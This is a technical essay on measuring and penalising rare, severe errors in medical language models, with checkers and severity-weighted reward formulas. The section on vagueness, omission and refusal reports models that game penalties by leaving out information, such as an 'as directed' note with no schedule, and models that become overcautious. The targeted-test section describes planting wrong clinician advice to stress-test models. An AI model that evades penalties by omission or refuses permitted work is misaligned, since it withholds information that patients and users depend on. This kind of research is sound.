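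$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the hospital finds no fatal error in 1,000 notes, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, three times system B's rate. System B would have a 37% chance of making no fatal error in 1,000 notes.

The table gives the limit for tests of different sizes, and the cost of fatal errors at that limit if each costs 1,000:

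| Notes tested, none with a fatal error | Highest plausible rate | Cost per 1,000 notes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 14,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 |

Finding no fatal errors in a test of 1,000 notes can't establish that system A has a lower cost than system B, because A could still make fatal errors that cost up to 2,990. Finding one fatal error isn't much more informative, since it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.56%. Assigning fatal errors a high cost makes the comparison depend on their rates, which are the least certain numbers in it.

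The rule also assumes that the outputs are independent, which they often aren't. The NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases, each with ten variants that change details irrelevant to the right advice, although a news report, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026), describes 1,100 real clinical cases. A model that misses something in one variant will probably miss it in the others. Wu and colleagues put the correlation within a case at 0.5 to 0.85. For groups of $m$ items with correlation $r$, the usual correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)r$. With 11 items per case, the 1,100 items are equivalent to between 116 and 183 independent ones. A model with no severe errors on the benchmark could still have a severe error rate of 1.6% to 2.6%. Wu and colleagues allow for this correlation by resampling whole cases when they calculate confidence intervals.

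A clean test result also stops being valid when the model changes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital that retrains its model every week and has agreed that at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check. The paper proposes a running statistical test that decides which answers to release and whose guarantee holds at every point in time, under certain assumptions about how the model changes. But the limit treats all failures alike, so a wrong guideline citation counts as much as a wrong dose. The guarantee also allows some excess over the limit, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers. Reducing the excess to 0.1 percentage points would take on the order of a million answers. The method therefore suits a 5% limit much better than a limit on fatal errors.

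Seismologists estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from small ones, and it would be convenient to predict rare catastrophic errors from common small ones in the same way. Wang tried this by fitting the slope to each model's errors on easy questions and extrapolating to errors of grade 3 or higher on hard questions. The predictions ranked the models weakly, with a correlation of 0.44, below the planned threshold of 0.75. They were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions raised the number of errors at every level of severity, by an amount that could not be estimated from the easy questions.

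### Targeted hard cases

Evaluators can find rare errors faster by testing the situations in which they expect them. If one discharge note in 1,000 concerns methotrexate, a random sample of 1,000 notes will contain about one such note, while a targeted test can use 1,000 patients who take methotrexate.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers added wrong recommendations from a clinician to the material they gave language models. Clinicians graded the harm of each recommendation on a World Health Organization scale from none to death, and the analysis used the 246 graded as harmful. Planting the recommendations provided enough cases in each grade to examine whether models resist a potentially fatal suggestion better than a mildly harmful one, whereas ordinary consultations would supply too few fatal suggestions for that comparison.

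Chen and colleagues similarly added misleading premises to lung cancer questions about treatment decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Even without such premises, Claude Opus 4's rate of critical errors was 3.3% on factual questions and 25% on questions where the evidence is incomplete. The 25% is very uncertain because it comes from only seven questions, but a test limited to factual questions would have missed the problem.

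Neither figure shows how often patients would meet these errors. The overall rate is a sum over types of situation $s$:

$$P(\text{fatal})=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{fatal}\mid s)$$

A targeted test estimates $P(\text{fatal}\mid s)$ for the situations it includes. The shares $P(s)$ have to come from records of actual use. A hospital that has both can multiply them to get each situation's contribution to the overall rate of fatal errors. If 1,000 methotrexate notes contain no fatal error, the rate among such notes is at most about 0.3%. Since they make up 0.1% of all notes, they contribute at most three in a million to the overall rate. A random sample of all notes would need about a million notes without a fatal error to establish a limit that low.

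The calculation works only if the test patients resemble the hospital's methotrexate patients. If the testers chose the most confusing cases they could find, the result would probably overstate the ordinary error rate. Targeted tests also can't cover situations nobody thought of, so a random sample is still needed to put at least a loose upper limit on the rate of other errors.

### Varying the weights

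A price of 1,000 for a fatal error is arbitrary, and critics can say the same of any other number. But a comparison may not need an exact price. If the fatal error costs $c$ and each slip costs 1, system B costs $4+c$ and system A costs 50, so A is better whenever $c$ is above 46. The table tries the ratios between the heaviest and lightest penalties in several schemes:

| Cost of the fatal error | Source of the number | System A | System B | Better system |
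|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | 50 | 5 | B |
| 10 | HealthBench, −10 points against −1 | 50 | 14 | B |
| 24 | NOHARM | 50 | 28 | B |
| 25 | MQM defaults | 50 | 29 | B |
| 30 | European Parliament | 50 | 34 | B |
| 46 | Break-even point | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| 1,000 | The worked example | 50 | 1,004 | A |

All of the published weights favor system B, which would kill a patient. The objection is partly right, because the choice of weights decides the result. But someone can prefer system A without defending the number 1,000, as long as they believe that a fatal overdose is worse than 46 misspelled words, which anyone who prefers system B has to deny.

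The published weights are low partly because their designers wanted stable rankings. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stability with the ability to tell systems apart. Wu and colleagues took the lowest weights that met their threshold for stability. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared weights of 9, 10, 15 and 25 for critical errors and chose 10 for stability, although its stability measure reached only 0.27 with that weight and about 0.05 with the others. Stability is a reasonable aim for a leaderboard, but weights chosen for it don't necessarily reflect harm. It can also discourage high weights, because a ranking that depends on a few heavily weighted errors will change when a new sample happens to contain one more or one fewer.

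The comparison depends just as much on the cost assigned to the small errors. Suppose system A's 50 errors were missing phone numbers instead of misspellings, and each delayed a patient's care and cost 25. System A would then cost 1,250. System B, with four such errors and the fatal one at 1,000, would cost 1,100, so B would be the better choice.

At the original prices, system B would be the better choice only if the fatal error occurred in fewer than 0.046 per 1,000 notes, or about one in 22,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take a test of about 65,000 notes with no fatal errors.

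## Checkers that inspect critical spans

An evaluation can give a fatal error its proper weight only after someone has found it. A pharmacist can read a few hundred notes closely, but not 100,000. To review that many, a hospital needs a critical-span checker, a program or model that picks out the few stretches of text that matter most and tests each one.

### Which words are critical

A span of text is critical if changing it alone would give a reader who trusts the text reason to act differently, in a way that could do serious harm. The "10" in "10 mg" is critical by this test, but the "10" in "page 10" is not, because a wrong page number wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time. A checker that only looked for numbers would treat the two alike.

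The replacement has to be a plausible error, since writing "10 milligrams" for "10 mg" doesn't change the meaning. The test also identifies critical spans outside the drug, dose and schedule. If "Extra doses can be dangerous" became "Extra doses can be harmless", a patient might well take more tablets.

The same phrase can also mean different things in different sentences. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) point out in *ConText* that a program reading medical records must determine whether a condition is negated, historical or hypothetical, or belongs to someone other than the patient. The "sore throat" in the pharmacist's note is hypothetical, because the patient doesn't have one yet.

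People can mark critical spans by hand. For *MedErrBench*, annotators marked the "important clinical words" in every case, such as the diagnosis or the decisive test result. A checker has to find such words in new text without annotations.

### Checking answer A

Answer A begins "Take methotrexate 10 mg once daily for arthritis". The checker first extracts the drug, the dose and the schedule. It then normalizes them, converting different expressions of the same thing to one form. "Mg" and "milligrams" become one unit, a brand name becomes the ingredient's name, and "once daily" becomes seven doses a week.

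Next, the checker pairs each value with its counterpart in the reference. It does this drug by drug, so that it never compares one drug's dose with another's. In daily use there is no pharmacist's note to serve as a reference, and the checker would use a source such as the prescription. For the two answers, the comparison looks like this:

| Field | Pharmacist's note | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
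| Drug | methotrexate | methotrexate | methotrexate |
| Single dose | 10 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| Doses per week | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total per week | 10 mg | 70 mg | 10 mg |

This checker tests whether the values are equal. Others compare a value with a dose limit, run code or look up a chemical in a hazard database. The checker then grades the severity of the error. A wrong methotrexate schedule gets the highest grade, while a misspelled "arthritis" would get the lowest.

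Finally, the checker passes the note, blocks it or refers it to a person. It blocks answer A and passes answer B, although answer A scores higher on every overlap measure. It refers notes that it can't settle. For example, "Take 10 mg every Monday" is a correct weekly schedule, but a program with no rule for weekdays can't convert it and should send the note to a pharmacist.

### Four kinds of checker

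Checkers differ mainly in how they find spans and what they test them against.

| Kind | Catches | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Field-by-field comparison | Wrong or missing values in listed fields | Anything the form has no field for |
| Negation rules | Findings that switch between present and absent | Denials in unexpected wording |
| Trained error detector | Errors like those in its training data | Small local errors and unfamiliar kinds of text |
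| Language model | Errors nobody listed in advance | The severity of what it finds |

Field-by-field comparison is the closest to the worked example. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) used it to test how well models read 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. The model fills in a form, and a scoring program compares it with one that people filled in. Because the output is a form, the program doesn't have to search for spans.

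Much of the work is deciding what counts as the same. The program merges variant characters but keeps comparison signs, because losing a "<" would change a clinical threshold. It pairs all the medicines at once, so one early mismatch can't cause others. For most medicines, the reference also lists the active ingredients with their accepted names. The program accepts a different salt of the same drug but not another drug from the same class.

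Entries in the medicine table either pass or fail, while other fields can earn partial credit. GPT-5.6 did best on medicines, with 57.8%, and the other three models scored between 47.1% and 55.1%. GPT-5.6 scored 77.8% on the rest of the form. Somil and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter grading of medicines explains at least part of this gap.

The benchmark also sorts invented entries by severity. Over 600 runs each, GPT-5.6 invented slightly fewer entries than Gemini 3.1 Pro (1,771 against 1,837), so it would rank better on a single count. But it had more entries in the most dangerous tier (600 against 530), which covers invented drugs and wrong active ingredients. That tier doesn't include a wrong schedule for a real drug. Writing "daily" instead of "weekly" would fail one entry in the medicine table and count no more than a mistake about whether to take the drug with meals.

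### Rules for negation

The word "no" can appear almost anywhere in a report, so a form has no obvious field for it. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a program that handles negation with a list of 35 phrases. Some, such as "no" and "without", mark a finding as absent if at most five words separate the two. NegEx ignores others, such as "not ruled out" and "gram-negative", because they only look like denials.

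A checker can run NegEx on both the output and the reference, then compare the results. NegEx marks the tumour as absent in "No evidence of tumour" and present in "Evidence of tumour", so the two don't match. The medical embedding model discussed earlier rated these phrases as nearly identical.

On 1,000 sentences from hospital discharge summaries, NegEx recognized 77.8% of the findings that doctors had judged absent. It left 94.5% of the other findings alone. Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of its correct detections. The word "not" was much less reliable, and only 58% of the findings that NegEx marked as absent because of it were actually absent.

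NegEx's five-word limit is crude. In an example from Chapman and colleagues, "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", the "no" applies only to the infiltrates. But four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", so NegEx would mark the fast heartbeat as absent too. Newer rules can end a negation at a semicolon, a contrast word or a new assertion.

Rules also fit the texts they were written for. Wu, Miller and colleagues compared rules and trained detectors on four collections of medical text in *Negation's Not Solved* (2014). Both did worse on collections they had not been adapted to. Even the reference labels followed different conventions. One collection counted "afebrile" as a denial of fever, while the other three did not, because the word contains no separate negation. A hospital should therefore test a negation checker on its own notes before adopting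 it.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from errors that people have marked, so nobody has to write rules. How it processes the text affects which errors it can locate. COMET, a trained translation metric, turns the translation and the reference into separate vectors before comparing them, while UNITE, a similar metric, processes both texts together. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) added invented text and errors in negation, names and numbers to English translations, then examined which words most influenced each metric's score.

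The words that influenced UNITE's scores coincided with the planted errors more often than those that influenced COMET's. COMET struggled most with negations, names and numbers. The team suspects that separate encoding makes mismatched numbers look alike. This fits the evidence on whole-text embeddings, but a word's influence on a score is only an indirect sign that the metric has detected an error.

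Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar wording, as the language-inference model did when it fell almost to chance on Frias's separately written texts.

### Language models that mark errors

A general language model can follow written instructions to mark each error in a text and grade its severity. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Prompts* (2026) on 600 translations from English into Russian. Professional linguists marked the errors and graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 are major. The researchers compared each checker's marks with those of two experts. A third expert's marks showed how much agreement to expect between people.

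| Checker | Errors found | Marks that matched an expert's | Major errors found | Major errors found and graded 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% | 54.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained detector | 18.3% | 36.4% | 33.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 74.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 46.9% | 72.2% | 56.8% |
| Three language models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 82.0% | not reported |

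GPT-5.4 found more of the major errors than the third expert did, and more than twice as many as the trained detector. For the result in the table, its prompt had short instructions and two carefully chosen examples that experts had annotated together. With a widely used older prompt, the same model found only 45.0% of the major errors.

Finding a major error was easier than grading it correctly. The last column leaves out errors that the checker found but graded 1 or 2. The third expert and GPT-5.4 each gave these low grades to about one in six of the major errors they found, and Claude Opus 4.6 to about one in five. A grade of 3 still counts as minor, so a system that blocked only errors graded as major would let even more major errors through.

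Popov and colleagues describe this as under-rating, which is only partly right. Experts from the same pool can't all be more lenient than one another, so their result must mostly reflect disagreement about which errors are major. GPT-5.4 wasn't lenient overall either, since it marked 1.55 major errors per translation and the expert marked 1.01. But the errors it marked as major weren't always the ones the experts had chosen, so a cutoff based on severity will still discard errors that the checker has found.

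The matching rule is also generous, because a mark counts if it overlaps an expert's mark by a single character. This favors checkers that mark long stretches. Under a stricter rule that gave credit in proportion to the overlap, the share of matching marks fell by 14 to 20 points for three single models and by about 6 points for the expert. A long mark is enough to direct a person to the right sentence, but it is less useful for a program that has to extract a dose and compare it.

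Combining the reports of three models found the most major errors. This cost about $1,720 per 10,000 translations, compared with about $48,920 for one professional annotator. A hospital could afford to check every note at that price, but the method may not work as well on prescriptions as it does on translations.

Small models can be especially poor at checking negated text. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well four of them detected false statements before and after the text was negated. On one dataset, Qwen3-4B's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 82.8 to 28.2, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 73.2 to 47.3. On the other two datasets, where the metric was accuracy, most of the drops were smaller. The four models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current models.

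### Planted errors in clinical text

Tests with planted medical errors come closer to the hospital's problem. The model usually has to judge first whether a text contains an error and then where it is. On the English part of *MedErrBench*, GPT-4o got the first task right for 59.6% of the texts and the second for only 34.6%. The best model, Doubao-1.5, scored 77.9% and 77.4%. The benchmark doesn't label severity, so the scores can't show whether models find dangerous errors more often than harmless ones.

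*MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) tested 11 models on 663 Japanese and 458 English texts, most of them based on medical exam questions. Slightly more than half contained an error. GPT-5 identified the faulty sentence in 96.3% of the English texts that had one.

But GPT-5's F1 score for deciding whether a text contained an error was 0.818, compared with 0.693 for a program that flagged every text. Together, these figures imply that GPT-5 also flagged between 44% and 50% of the correct English texts. A smaller model that the team trained for the task also raised too many false alarms. On a related test, it found the faulty sentence more often than two doctors did (90.6% against 76.7% and 64.6%), but its false alarms made it worse than both at deciding whether a text contained an error.

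Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, too, flagged correct notes: 27.7% of them when it had only instructions, and 21.1% when it had ten similar notes as examples.

The tests are easier than real checking in some ways. The instructions in *MEDRECT* tell the model that a text has either one error or none, and each error fits in a single sentence. Only 11 of the 610 faulty texts contain a wrong dose, the kind of error most like the one in answer A, so the benchmark can't measure how well models find such errors.

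### Errors that spans don't show

A checker can't inspect a missing warning. If an answer left out "Extra doses can be dangerous", every remaining span could still be correct. In the Russian translations, omissions made up about one in 1,000 marked errors. That may be partly because good translations rarely leave things out, but it is also hard to mark text that isn't there. The NOHARM results showed that omissions are a much larger problem in medical advice. To catch them, a checker needs a list of required content, such as the warnings that must accompany each drug. *RxScribe Bench* in effect has such a list, because it counts a blank field as a miss when the prescription contains a value.

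An error can also lie in the relation between two correct spans. Suppose a patient takes methotrexate once weekly and a blood pressure tablet once daily, and the model swaps the schedules. Both drug names and both schedules still appear in the reference, so a checker that looks up each span separately finds nothing wrong. A checker that compares each drug and its schedule as a pair will find the swap.

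People make such swaps too. Chapman and colleagues reported that NegEx had a sensitivity of 77.8% and a specificity of 94.5%. *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing*, a later paper on medical records, cites the same study but swaps the two figures. A reader of the later paper would conclude that NegEx rarely misses a denial, when it missed more than a fifth of them. Errors in relations that run across several sentences are harder still to catch, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models often missed them.

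The reference answers used to score a checker may be wrong. Clinicians who reviewed the Arabic part of *MedErrBench* found problems in about 12% of the data, including outdated procedures and clinically inappropriate corrections. In the English test set, 7.5% of items had wrong labels, but most of these confused two types of error, which is less serious. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) produces its reference answers with rules similar to NegEx's, so a checker that classifies a negated finding correctly can lose credit if the rules misclassify it.

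If the hospital's reference were wrong, the checker would block a correct note and pass one that repeats the reference's mistake. Comparing the reference with the original prescription would expose many such mistakes, and a person could settle the disagreements.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms when the error is rare. Suppose one note in 1,000 contains a fatal error. The checker catches 95% of these errors, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of sound notes. For 100,000 notes, the numbers are:

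| | Fatal error | No fatal error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or 1.9%. In general, if $p$ is the rate of fatal errors, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

This is hard to see on benchmarks because so many of their texts contain errors. On the English part of *MEDRECT*, where 53% of the texts contain errors, about 96% of the same checker's alarms would be real. With GPT-4.1's false alarm rate of 21.1%, fewer than 0.5% of the hospital's alarms would be real, even if the model caught every fatal error.

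A checker can also easily reach a false alarm rate of 5%. If it tests five spans in each note and wrongly flags 1% of sound spans, independently, it will flag 4.9% of sound notes. For half of its alarms to be real, the false alarm rate per note would have to be about 0.1%.

The checker is still useful even though a low share of its alarms are real. Under the earlier penalties of 1 for holding a note and 1,000 for releasing a fatal error, releasing all 100,000 notes unchecked would give a total penalty of 100,000. With the checker, the total would be 10,090, with 5,090 from the held notes and 5,000 from the five errors that got through.

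This assumes that the pharmacist checks the last flagged note as carefully as the first. With about 53 false alarms for every real one, a busy pharmacist could easily learn to approve flagged notes at a glance. If the pharmacist then released half of the real errors, the cost would rise to 57,590.

A second checker could reduce the pharmacist's workload by examining only the notes the first one flagged. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the pharmacist would see 340 alarms instead of 5,090, and 27% of them would be real. But the two checkers together would miss nearly ten fatal errors instead of five. At the hospital's prices, the total cost would still be 10,090, so the second checker would save money only if the shorter list made the pharmacist more careful.

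## Rewards with severity penalties and vetoes

A critical-span checker can stop a dangerous note from reaching a patient, but the model will keep writing such notes. Developers can change what the model writes by including the checker's findings in the training reward.

### Three formulas

Let $s$ be an answer's similarity to the reference, from 0 to 1. A penalty reward subtracts an amount $\lambda_k$ for each error $k$ that the checker finds, with larger amounts for more severe errors:

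$$R_{\text{penalty}}=s-\sum_k\lambda_k$$

A veto reward ignores similarity once the checker finds a severe error, and gives the answer the lowest possible reward:

$$R_{\text{veto}}=\begin{cases}R_{\min} & \text{if the answer contains a severe error}\\ s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A fact reward leaves similarity out. The checker has a list of facts with weights $w_j$, and $f_j$ is 1 if the answer states fact $j$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't:

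$$R_{\text{facts}}=\frac{\sum_j w_jf_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

On ROUGE-1, answer A scores 0.975 and answer B scores 0.65, so the penalty reward ranks B first only if the penalty for a wrong schedule is more than 0.325. The safe rewordings in the earlier training example scored 0.60, so ranking them above A requires a penalty of more than 0.375. The gap between A and B is wider on BLEU, so the penalty there would have to be about 0.7. Any penalty above 1 is enough to rank every safe answer above A, because similarity is always between 0 and 1.

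The table applies a penalty of 1, a veto with a minimum of 0, and a fact reward with equal weights for drug, dose and schedule. The last row is the pharmacist's note with "as directed" in place of "once weekly".

| Note | Penalty | Veto | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A ("daily", dangerous) | −0.025 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Answer B (reworded, safe) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 |
| "As directed" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

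All three formulas rank answer B above answer A. But the penalty and the veto give their highest reward to a note that leaves out when to take the drug. A separate penalty for a missing schedule would correct this if it were larger than 0.30. It should also be smaller than the penalty for a wrong schedule. Otherwise, a model that wasn't sure of the schedule would never score lower by guessing than by leaving it out.

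The fact reward avoids that mistake, but it also gives full marks to a note that contains only "methotrexate 10 mg once weekly". It would give full marks even to a note that called extra doses harmless, because none of the three facts covers the warning against extra doses.

### How large the penalty should be

In GRPO, an answer's advantage in a group of eight can't fall below −2.65, so a larger penalty doesn't always have a larger effect. In the group with one answer A and seven safe rewordings, any penalty above 0.375 puts answer A at that limit.

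A very large penalty does harm in a mixed group. Suppose the eight similarity scores run from 0.55 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05, as in the earlier example, and the highest-scoring answer contains a fatal error.

| Penalty | Advantage of the fatal answer | Best safe answer | Worst safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.53 | +1.09 | −1.53 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +1.60 | −1.60 |
| 1 | −2.49 | +0.89 | −0.18 |
| 10 | −2.64 | +0.42 | +0.33 |

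Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 barely changes the fatal answer's advantage, but it nearly eliminates the difference between the advantages of the best and worst safe answers. The model then learns little from the group beyond avoiding the fatal answer. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for caregiving, replaces the usual advantages with ones based on rank, so the fatal answer comes last and the others keep their spacing. This change raised the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.77 in the paper's tests.

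A veto, by contrast, gives little signal when most answers fail. If 90% of a model's answers to a prompt contain a severe error, 43% of its groups of eight answers will contain only failures. Every answer in those groups gets the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero. When only one answer in a group passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 however poor it is otherwise, and the seven failures get −0.38 each however severe their errors are.

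A penalty reward would still rank the failures. But if all eight notes contained "daily", it would rank them by similarity and reinforce the fatal note closest to the reference, which is worse than giving no signal.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes a way around this for long consultations. The procedure gives a faulty step only a fraction of the consultation's reward, but compares that fraction with the group's average before any reductions. If all eight answers in the mixed group above had the same fault and kept a tenth of their rewards, their advantages would range from −5.5 to −5.8. The model would learn to avoid the fault, but not what to write instead. The report's example of a severe violation is repetition, which is seldom dangerous.

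### Subtracting the worst flag

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used penalties to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to interview psychiatric patients. Another model played the patients, and a larger one graded each interview. With a clinical score $C$ between 0 and 1, the reward for GRPO was

$$R=\operatorname{clip}\big(3C-\max_i F_i-\max_j G_j-E,\ -6,\ 3\big)$$

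The $F_i$ are penalties for four faults, including a treatment that is unsafe for the patient (3.0) and invented facts (2.0). The $G_j$ cover four more, including missed warning signs (2.0) and under-triage (1.5), which means failing to send a patient in a life-threatening crisis to urgent care. $E$ covers technical errors and overlong interviews. Only the worst fault in each group counts, so that one mistake isn't penalized several times. As a result, a model that has already recommended an unsafe treatment gets no further penalty for inventing facts.

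The clip function sets the lower limit at −6. A higher limit could erase differences in severity. If it were 0, an interview with a clinical score of 0.5 would get 0 for either an invented fact or an unsafe treatment. The flags alone can't bring the reward below −5, so the limit of −6 preserves those differences.

The penalty sizes are more questionable. The penalty for an unsafe treatment cancels even a perfect clinical score, but the penalty for under-triage is half as large. An otherwise perfect interview that sends a suicidal patient home could still receive a reward of up to 1.5, the same as a safe interview with a clinical score of 0.5. The actual reward would be somewhat lower because the clinical score also covers triage.

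The team tested the trained model and the original on 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behavior:

| Failure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed warning signs | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Under-triage | 30.5% | 12.9% |

This is unusually direct evidence because it counts severe failures separately. But the team didn't train a version without the penalties, so the clinical score may account for some of the improvement. The judge also came from the same model family that supplied the training reward. On a separate set of 127 ordinary cases, switching to an OpenAI judge reduced the measured gain from 0.270 to 0.165.

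Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, used a much smaller penalty to train a therapy chatbot. Their reward adds up nine skill scores, each from 0 to 1, and subtracts 0.1 for each of four safety violations, such as failing to respond to a crisis. A violation therefore lowers the reward no more than a slightly worse rating on one skill does. Even so, the violation rate that human experts recorded fell from 0.38 to 0.20. A small penalty can work in GRPO when the answers in a group are otherwise similar, but an unsafe answer would still get a higher reward than a safe one if it scored much better on the nine skills.

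### Weighting claims by severity

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) applies penalties to separate claims in image captions. A judge model compares a caption with a reference, checks each difference against the image, and grades any error from 1 to 3. The three grades have weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If the judge finds $D$ differences, and the weighted errors add up to $E_A$ for the caption and $E_B$ for the reference, the main version of the reward is

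$$R=\frac12-\frac{E_A-E_B}{2\times1.6\,D}$$

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 10,000 images with groups of eight. The judge uses the reference only as a guide to what to check, so the model can earn credit for being right where the reference is wrong.

If a similar judge compared each answer with the pharmacist's note, answer A's only difference would be an error of the highest grade, and it would get 0. Answer B would have only harmless differences and get 0.5. If one of $D$ differences is an error of the highest grade and the rest are harmless, the reward is $1/2-1/(2D)$, so nine added harmless differences would raise answer A's reward to 0.45. Dividing by the number of differences dilutes a fatal error, much as a longer text does in a word-overlap score.

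The grades also depend more on the kind of error than on its consequences. A false claim normally gets a 3 and a missing detail a 2, so a wrong number of chairs would normally get the same grade as a wrong number of tablets.

### Concepts and salience

*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* comes closer to a fact reward. It uses the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary that gives each medical concept an identifier. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share an identifier, while heparin and warfarin have different ones. The overlap score uses the same formula as ROUGE-1 but counts identifiers instead of words. If the reference answer is just "heparin", the answer "warfarin" gets 0, even if the two drugs have similar embeddings.

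The advantage shrinks in longer answers. If a note contains ten concepts and the model gets one wrong, the overlap is still 0.9. If the model swaps the schedules of two drugs, the overlap is 1. The program that identifies the concepts also makes mistakes, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.67.

Concept overlap makes up 0.3 of the full reward, and a small penalty for repetition accounts for 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from a judge model, which is supposed to cover safety. The judge gives a probability $p_k$ to each score $k$ from 0 to 5, and its part of the reward is

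$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log_2 6},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2p_k$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how uncertain the judge is. The formula rewards certainty about any score, although the paper describes it as a reward for high scores. If the judge were certain that answer A deserved 0, A would still get the full reward, unless the training code differs from the printed formula.

The researchers trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical exam questions. It gave the exact reference answer to 70.0% of 500 test questions, compared with 68.0% after supervised fine-tuning, a difference that could be due to chance. Its overlap with the reference answers rose more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.202. The exact-match rate was 59.2% when the reward used concept overlap without the judge, and 66.7% when it used the judge without concept overlap. Adding concept overlap to the judge therefore gained about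 three points, which could also be due to chance. None of these measures separates a dangerous drug substitution from a harmless one.

*MedGuardBench* (2026) uses a more direct fact reward for a narrower task. A model decides whether a medicine is safe for a particular patient and names the risks, and the reward compares both with checked labels. This training caught more unsafe cases than any other method, but another method got more decisions right overall.

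For free text, *Baichuan-M3* splits an answer into separate claims and searches medical sources to mark each one as supported, refuted or uncertain. It weights each claim by what it calls saliency. If $w_k$ is the weight of claim $k$, the penalty is

$$P=\frac{\sum_{k\ \text{not supported}}w_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Each claim's weight is its highest cosine similarity with any sentence in the same answer. The weights are meant to penalize errors in central diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal ones, but this similarity has no clear connection with harm. If "Take methotrexate once daily" and "Drink plenty of fluids" were each a full sentence, both claims would have a weight near 1. A wrong dose in a long sentence about several other things would probably have a lower weight, though it would be just as dangerous. In an answer with 20 equally weighted claims, one fatal claim lowers the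 reward by at most 0.05.

The penalty for a fatal claim may be even smaller, because the training procedure multiplies it by a factor that depends on the answer's score for the task itself. The factor rises from almost 0 at a task score of 0.75 to almost 1 at 0.95. This lets the model learn to reason before the penalty for factual errors becomes large, but a fatal claim in an answer with a task score of 0.70 receives almost no penalty.

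To save time, the fact checker also reuses its verdict on an earlier claim if the new one has a similar embedding. According to the report, this can confuse claims that have "subtle dosage differences". The report's remedy, a further step that groups claims by cosine similarity, has the same weakness.

### Vagueness, omission and refusal

A model can avoid penalties by writing less, as the "as directed" note does. In the caption experiments, training on one overall score from a judge led to shorter captions that made fewer false claims but left out more of the image. Raising the severity weights in *ClaimDiff-RL* had a similar effect, although the total number of errors still fell.

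The caption reward therefore includes a penalty for hedging. Each caption may contain one phrase such as "possibly" or "might be" per 90 words, and each further one reduces the reward by about 10%. Hedging phrases made up 1.75% of the word count without the penalty and 0.89% with it. A list of hedging phrases wouldn't catch "as directed", which isn't a hedge but leaves out the same information. To catch it, the checker needs a rule that the note must contain a schedule.

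Baichuan's researchers saw a similar problem when they subtracted a fixed penalty for false claims. The model made fewer false claims, but its medical reasoning score fell sharply, which the researchers attributed to overcautious answers. Making the penalty depend on the task score prevented most of that loss.

If a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −4.5, answering earns more than refusing on average only when the model has at least an 82% chance of being right. But in a group with seven refusals and one answer, normalizing rewards within the group gives the answer +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty. When answers are that rare, training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

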